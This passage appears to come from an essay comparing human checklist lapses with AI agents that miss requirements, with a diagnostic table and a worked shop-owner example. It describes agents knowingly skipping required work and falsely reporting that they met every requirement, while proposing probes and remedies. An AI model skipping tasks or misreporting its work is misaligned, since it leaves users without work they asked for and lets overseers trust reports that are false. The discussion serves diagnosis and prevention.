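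The task itself may matter more. A request for a detailed incident report invites a list, so a ban on bullet points has to overcome a habit, much like the instruction to turn to 330 instead of 300. Once a model has used bullet points, they also stay in its context as an example to copy. Each response that includes the incident number gives the model an example that makes the next one easier to get right, but following a ban leaves no such example. Gamage acknowledges that this could explain some of the decline and suggests replacing the model's earlier responses with ones that follow every rule. Any decline that remained couldn't come from the model copying its own mistakes.

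Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at regular intervals, but none of the experiment's three conditions tested this. A filter that rejects any response containing bullet points would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model's attention to the rule. But disclosures of confidential information are much harder for a program to detect.

### Boredom, rank and identical copies

Some differences make remedies designed for people work better on agents. Pilots who read the same checklist ten times a day start answering from memory, and many people resent forms. An agent doesn't get bored like this, and it can restart a 50-item list after every interruption, which is impractical for a crew. A model that checks another's work also has no career to protect, whereas junior staff may hesitate to stop a surgeon.

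That removes one reason for keeping lists short, but others remain. One of Wang and Sun's experiments varied only the number of categories the model had to report, keeping the stream the same length. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories and right less than 5 percent of the time with 46. Lengthening each value from one word to ten brought every model's accuracy below 40 percent. An agent will probably check a long list more accurately if the harness presents one short item at a time.

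A checking model can lack independence even when no hierarchy pressures it to agree. If it accepts a confident closing message, it makes much the same error as a nurse who trusts a confident surgeon, even though disagreeing carries no risk for the model.

Two pilots have also learned from different instructors and flights, while two copies of a model have had exactly the same training. As the previous section showed, repeating a check adds little if every checker tends to miss the same errors. Using a different model helps only if its faults are different, and all 39 models in Chattaraj and Raj's experiment had more trouble with the latest value than with the first. For a requirement that has changed several times, the user or an ordinary program that stores only the latest version may be a better second check than another model.

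### Finding out why a requirement is missing

A missing requirement looks the same whatever the cause, so anyone choosing a remedy has to find the cause first. The table lists a probe for each possible cause.

| Cause | Probe | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lost: the requirement was no longer in the context | Search the text that the harness sent to the model at that point | Keep the original request and restore it after compaction |
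| Overlooked: it was in the context but had no effect | Copy the conversation before the step. Ask about the requirement in one copy and name it as due in another | Name the requirement when it is due, and remove outdated versions |
| Misread: the agent acted on a wrong interpretation | Have the agent describe the finished work in concrete terms, and compare this with what the user meant | Correct the interpretation before work starts |
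| Skipped: the agent had the right requirement but stopped before meeting it | Rerun the job with credit for partial work, or with a check the agent can't avoid, and see whether its behaviour changes | Block submission until there is evidence, or change what training rewards |
| Falsely reported: the agent claimed work it hadn't done | Compare the claim with the record of its actions | Build the report from that record, and accept "not done" as an answer |

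A false report doesn't explain why the work is missing, so it can occur with any of the other four causes. For example, an agent may lose a requirement during compaction and then claim to have met every requirement.

Suppose the shop owner finds that the help page still has no instructions for downloading invoices. The harness's log shows that her request was in the context throughout, so the agent hadn't lost it. She copies the conversation from just before the agent finished and asks the agent in the copy which page it has to update. If it names the staff manual, it misread her. If it names the right page, she makes another copy from the same point and tells the agent that the help page is now due. If it then updates the page, it had probably overlooked the requirement, and a well-timed reminder should help. If it still submits without updating the page, it is more likely that the agent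 knowingly skipped the update, and she could try rewarding an honest partial report.

Her conclusion would still be uncertain. Asking about the page could correct a misreading, and naming it as due suggests that someone will check it, which could stop an agent from skipping it. An agent may also behave differently each time, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Repeated runs would show which explanation is more likely. A user would rarely do them for one help page, but a company that sees the same omission in hundreds of jobs has much more reason to.

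### Is a functional likeness enough?

Defenders of the comparison can accept these differences and still argue that the same remedy can work for lapses with different causes. A bank machine that returns the card before the cash helps both distracted and tired customers remember their card. Similarly, a harness that rejects incomplete submissions prevents the omission whether the agent overlooked the requirement or skipped it.

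Wang and Sun defend their use of human memory tests on similar grounds. Such tests let researchers change one thing at a time and find the conditions under which a model fails, which is useful even before anyone understands its internal workings. Their experiments show the value and limits of this approach. Research on people led them to test interference, but it also suggested telling models to forget, which barely helped. The fake exchange did help, and they describe it as imitating how people shut out outdated information.

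The analogy suggested both a remedy that worked and one that failed, and arguably gave no way to tell in advance which was which. That is a good reason to test each borrowed remedy on agents, though a stronger one for some remedies than for others. A block on submission depends only on the agent having to submit, whereas an instruction to forget depends on how the model processes that instruction, and human memory is a poor guide to that.
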